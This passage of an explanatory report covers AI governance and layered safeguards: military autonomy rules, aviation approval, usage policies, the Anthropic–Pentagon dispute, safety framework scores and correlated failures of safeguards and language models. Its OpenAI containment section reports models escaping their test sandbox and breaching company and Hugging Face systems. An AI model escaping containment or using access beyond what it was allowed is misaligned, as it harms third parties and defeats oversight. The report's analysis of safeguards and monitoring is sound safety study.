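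The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban them or require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Senior officials review most such weapons before development starts and again before troops use them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.

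The Department is responsible for detecting and stopping breaches of its own directive, which it can also rewrite. Its Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress can question officials and withhold money, but outsiders rarely see the test results they would need to estimate a failure rate, so the directive's effect on wrongful deaths is unknown.

### Approval for a declared domain in aviation

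Aviation regulators examine a system before anyone may use it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to extend this practice to AI. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says an applicant would have to show that the system works safely within its "declared operational domain", which is similar to the area where a robotaxi company says its cars can drive. The regulator would also ask what the system should not be used for and how the operator will detect misuse or declining performance.

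EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

How much evidence is required depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. If someone fully and independently checks everything a software tool produces, the tool may not need separate approval. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which fits the evidence on automation bias.

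These rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which drafts detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026 it published the proposed third issue of its concept paper, which it says adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning and covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

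Approval would make a system's technical limits legally binding. For example, a regulator could approve the collision-avoidance networks that Bak and Tran analysed, but only for the speeds at which the proof succeeded. Airliners' very low accident rate suggests that strict approval is compatible with high safety. But that rate also reflects staff training, maintenance and decades of accident investigation, and it comes almost entirely from aircraft whose critical software does not learn from data.

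### Usage policies and closed accounts

A developer's usage policy is a contract in which customers agree not to use a model for certain purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic backs up its policy for the commercial version of Claude. Training makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and separate safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The policy restricts uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready".

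A developer that can monitor its model's use can spot a breach and close the account. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. It closed the accounts as it identified them. The case also shows that detection can come after the damage. Such reports do not show what share of misuse a developer catches, because they leave out the cases it misses. A rise in closed accounts could mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

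### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, the version it makes for national security users. Once it supplies the model to the Department of Defense (which the government now also calls the Department of War) or to a main contractor, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no direct way to tell whether the Department complied.

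In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

The Department's main reason was that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. According to Michael, Anthropic had said in a negotiation that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Department that the company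 did not object to that use.

Testers can measure how reliable a model is in a weapon, and the reviews under Directive 3000.09 could examine this. Better testing would not settle the argument about surveillance, the other prohibited use, because a system that worked perfectly could do the most damage to privacy.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

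Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California set aside the first designation, which rested on a law about sabotage by an adversary, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also noted that the Department had kept negotiating after the designation, with Michael writing "I think we are very close here". The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

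On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation relied on a broader law from 2018, under which the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without having a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it resisted the Secretary's demands.

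The second designation remains in force. It allows the Department to keep removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

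Anthropic kept its limit but lost much of its ability to apply it to the Department. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks. Hegseth had already ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". If the other suppliers accept that term, the law and the Department's own directive are the main limits left on autonomous weapons.

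The dispute also shows how much money a developer can lose by refusing a powerful customer. Anthropic estimated that the original measures, if the courts allowed them to return, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might have signed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contract ever prevented a harmful use, because only the Department could count such cases.

### Project Glasswing

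A developer can also decide who gets a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected users its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws can help owners repair them or attackers exploit them, so Anthropic limited access to give defenders a head start. It briefed senior US officials before making the model available outside the company, and later gave access to government partners. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it while the Department was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

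Restricted access is an enforced limit for people without access, unless someone steals the model or a login. For those with access, it works more like a usage policy. The developer can choose trustworthy organisations and withdraw access from any that break the terms, but it has to notice the breach first.

A count of the flaws that these users find would not measure how much safer people are. A head start protects people only to the extent that someone uses it to repair flaws, and a repair prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. No count would include the most important effect of restricting the model, which is the attacks that never happened because criminals could not use it.

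### OpenAI's containment rules

Developers also restrict what a model can reach while they are training and testing it. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

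The changes OpenAI made after July did not prevent another breach. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out stricter rules:

- Frontier models train with no live internet access.
- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.
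- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.
- A model must pass a review before staff can use it, and another before release.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors every internal use in which a model has tools.

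Cutting the connection does not depend on the model's cooperation, but models have already got around isolation that engineers believed was adequate. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order, so an unnoticed breach can last much longer. A program can send a stolen password out of the network in far less than 35 seconds.

The reviews rely on written arguments about safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to meet for AI. OpenAI itself writes the rules, runs the monitors and decides whether its models pass.

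It is too early to judge the result. Suppose that before the new rules a breach happened on average once every two months. Two months without one would then occur 37% of the time even if nothing had improved. That chance would fall to 5% after about six months without a reported breach, but only if OpenAI detected and disclosed every breach that happened.

### Scores for company safety frameworks

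Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The table compares the median in each area with the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found in any of the twelve.

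| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

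The scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies' practice may differ from their documents, that scoring involves judgment, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company could double its score by rewriting its framework without making its models safer. A careful company could also score poorly because it did not write everything down.

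California's SB-53 gives these documents some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Because vague commitments are hard to violate, the law may also give companies a reason to commit to less.

### Users who go elsewhere

A common objection is that strict limits push people to less restricted models. The effect on harm then depends on how many of them succeed there. If a limit stops a share *b* of harmful uses, and a share *s* of those users get equivalent help elsewhere, the relative reduction in harm is

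*b*(1 − *s*)

Suppose a developer blocks 90% of attempts to use its model for fraud, and two-thirds of the people it blocks succeed with another model. Fraud falls by only 30%, although the developer records a 90% block rate. If everyone it blocks can switch, the limit only delays fraud.

The Department of Defense is a clear example of a customer that switched, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But it is only one customer, and an unusually powerful one. A fraudster may have less choice, particularly if the most capable models all have similar limits. The objection is therefore weaker against a law that binds every supplier than against one company's policy. It is also weaker for Mythos, as long as nobody else offers a model with the same skills. Stelling and colleagues point to a related danger. Several developers measure risk relative to their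 competitors, so if one loosens its limits, the others can justify doing the same.

Limits also block useful work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access suited to the agency's work. The court order does not give the number of refusals or describe any harm from the delay, so the case does not show how much the limits hindered the agency. OpenAI raises the same concern about cybersecurity. It sees a brief period in which strong models could give defenders an advantage over attackers, and it wants defenders to have those models before that period ends.

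Exceptions for vetted users can reduce this problem, as they did for the disease agency. But someone has to check each applicant, and a federal agency can get a developer's attention more easily than a small hospital whose security staff need the same model.

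## Whether several safeguards together multiply protection

Every measure in the earlier sections lets some failures through, so developers usually combine several. If each safeguard catches most of what the others miss, together they could reach a lower failure rate than any could reach alone. How much lower depends on how often they fail on the same case.

### Dividing a failure target among the parts

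Safety engineers decide how often the whole system may cause a given harm, then give each part a share of that allowance. For a part that works continuously, such as a flight control computer, they state the limit in failures per hour. For a part that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system, they state it as the probability of failure on demand, the share of emergencies in which the part fails to act.

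A safety integrity level grades how dependable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, has four levels. The strictest allows a function that acts only on demand to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Carmakers use a related scale, described by Salako and Muhammad (2026) in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, which grades a hazard by its severity, people's exposure to it and their ability to control it. The grade determines how rigorous development must be, but rigorous development does not guarantee a particular failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it astonishing that engineers still disagreed about what following the practices for a given level proves.

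Pai (2025) works through the division for an aircraft emergency braking system in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks camera images for No Entry signs, and the system warns the pilots if the network finds one.

1. A missing or false warning counts as a minor failure, partly because the pilots also watch for signs. The limit is one per 1,000 flight hours.
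2. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the system, allows four flights in 10,000 to have a failure caused by the network missing a sign.
3. An average flight passes two signs, so the allowance halves to 2 in 10,000.
4. The network has time to examine 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. To meet the allowance, the network may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images. Pai sets the limit at 10%.

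If a network misses a sign in 10% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is only about 1 in 20,000, which would make the system very reliable. But the images are successive pictures of the same sign, so one cause can produce errors in all of them. If glare hid one sign in 1,000 throughout the approach, the system would miss at least one sign in 1,000, five times the allowed rate.

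Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements and that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic sequences. This defence works if the engineers test whole approaches as well as single images. By the rule of three, they would need to test about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to applying such methods to AI at all. Engineers developed them for hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of flaws in its design. Pai answers that a network's inputs vary at random, so the network still has a probability of failure. However, that probability holds only for a particular mix of inputs, so distribution shift can change it.

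### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The share of cases that gets past all three is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose 5% of cases defeat all three for a shared reason, such as fog that blinds every camera. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other cases. The share that gets through is

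0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A weakness shared by all three safeguards raises their combined failure rate fifty-fold, from 0.1% to about 5%, although testing each one separately would still show a 10% failure rate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the combined rate at about 5%, whereas adding a fourth independent safeguard to three independent ones would cut it from 0.1% to 0.01%. More safeguards can also mean more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly blocks 1% of safe cases, together they may block up to 3%.

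Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two safeguards with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. If each safeguard misses 10% of cases, both miss 1% when ρ is 0, 3.7% when ρ is 0.3, and 10% when ρ is 1, which is no better than one safeguard alone.

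### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. They expected the teams to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson reported a test of that expectation in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

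Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently.

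Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others considered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Working at separate universities did not prevent this, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson first examined appeared in programs from both.

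Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The true figure is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000.

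Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on a casual development process and too little testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been reported. They also found no sign that the critics had tested whether failures were independent. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

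Extra versions can still help, and neither study showed otherwise. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs failed on an average of 0.004% of cases, 94% less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.0001%, so a calculation that assumed independence would have understated the failure rate almost fortyfold. The programs were short and nearly all the programmers had little professional experience, so the exact ratio may not apply elsewhere.

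### Shared errors among language models

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. Developers also use one model to check another. However, models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes:

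effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With *k* = 9 models and φ = 0.391, the panel has 2.2 effective votes. Kohli also varied the size of the panel, which is much like adding safeguards one at a time. Five models gave an average of 1.96 effective votes, and the last four added 0.22 in total. The full panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. The answers counted as correct were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, so the models may share fewer errors on questions with clear answers.

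Different language models can still fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A calculation that used the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%, so a developer who tests safeguards two at a time may underestimate how often all of them fail together. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and some of those may be badly worded or wrongly marked, which would cause every model to fail.

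The value of extra models also depends on how a system combines them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A set of safeguards in which any one can block an action could benefit from a single correct model, but any model's false alarm would also block an action.

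Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgments from the models' activations. Both models accepted 9.8% of false statements in pairs from the same family and 8.9% in pairs from different families, although the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. About half of the shared misses came from the formula's first term, the product of the two error rates, which a lower correlation does not reduce.

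More accurate models tend to make more similar errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They also make fewer errors, so shared errors may still become rarer as models improve, but more slowly than one would expect from each model's score alone.

Few studies add or remove real safeguards one at a time. Garby and colleagues did this with CaMeL, but its fixed plan alone stopped nearly every attack, so too few got through to show whether adding the data-flow rules multiplied the protection.

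### Making safeguards fail differently

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers create diversity deliberately, by looking for events that could disable several parts at once and then changing the design. Engineers learned that copies of the same part are not enough when a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant aircraft system and the aircraft crashed.

When cameras share a weakness, as Tesla's do in fog, the most direct remedy is often a different kind of sensor. Suppose one camera network misses 10% of obstacles. Adding a second network that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% of obstacles undetected. Adding a radar with a simple braking rule instead leaves only 2% undetected, even though the radar alone misses 20%, because its misses are independent of the camera network's.

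When safeguards must share a sensor, designers can train them on different data or put a fixed rule beside a learned model. Gaps in the training data do not affect the rule, but its author may have overlooked the same situations as the people who collected the data. Salako and Muhammad describe a design for automated cars that, like the Simplex architecture, adds a separate checker and a fallback.

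Two older systems show why the fallback matters. The Airbus A310 runs two different programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnects the system if their outputs differ too much, because the crew can land without it. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs gave different results. Neither system had to determine which program was right. But if both programs make the same mistake, their outputs match and the fallback never starts.

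### When protection invites more risk

An extra safeguard can also change what people do. Supporters of N-version programming argued that each version would need less testing because the vote would catch its faults. Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that buyers could get the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar habit among engineers, who replace hardware with software to make a product more reliable, then use the software to add features, which makes design faults more likely.

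If a second safeguard cuts the share of dangerous cases missed from 10% to 2%, the number of misses falls by 80%, provided the number of dangerous cases stays the same. If the operator then accepts three times as many dangerous cases, the number of misses falls by only 40%.

Safeguards can also become less independent over time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a typical AI company that lets agents write its code. They concluded that routine work can gradually reduce this independence without any part failing. For example, a reviewer might read code less closely after an automated monitor has passed it, and so miss what the monitor missed. Their analysis, based on public documents, shows how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

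### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini defend such targets as reasonable but argue that nobody can demonstrate the rate by testing.

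Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. In their analysis, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

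Combining safeguards does not avoid the need for a very large number of trials. Engineers can show that each of three safeguards fails less than once in 1,000 demands by running about 3,000 trials of each without a failure. If the three fail independently, they will all fail together less than once in a billion demands. But proving that they remain independent at such low rates would take about as many trials as testing the whole system, roughly three billion.

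Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, but Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that doubts about the test software then limit what engineers can claim. Targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed no more than one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

One reply is that assessors usually have some evidence about a system before testing it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. An assessor might be 80% confident, from other evidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method uses whichever starting beliefs consistent with this statement lead to the most cautious conclusion. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), fairly high prior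 confidence could reduce the required test miles to a feasible number.

The assessor then has to justify that confidence, which is difficult for a new kind of system. If a company's method has produced ten safe systems out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives an 8% chance that the next will not be safe. They also calculate that an assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants to show an even chance of a million hours without failure, must essentially believe in that reliability from the start.

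Another response is to gather the missing evidence after deployment. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty that makes deployment hard to justify. It recommends relying at first on testing, sound engineering and a good safety culture, and on feedback after release. Littlewood and Strigini likewise suggest that regulators could openly accept more risk early in a system's life by setting looser targets.

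Deploying in stages limits the harm while evidence accumulates. By the formula above, a fleet that has driven a million miles without a serious failure has a 95% chance of driving another 50,000 safely. If each stage adds 5% to the total mileage, the total doubles after about 14 stages, but the chance of getting that far without a serious failure is only 50%. Strong prior evidence that the cars are safe would improve these odds. Staging lets the operator stop while the fleet is small, but it does not make the cars safer.

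The feedback must also include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad found that failure counts that aren't broken down by type can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, four errors in 50,000 decisions by an emergency brake could be four needless stops or four missed pedestrians.
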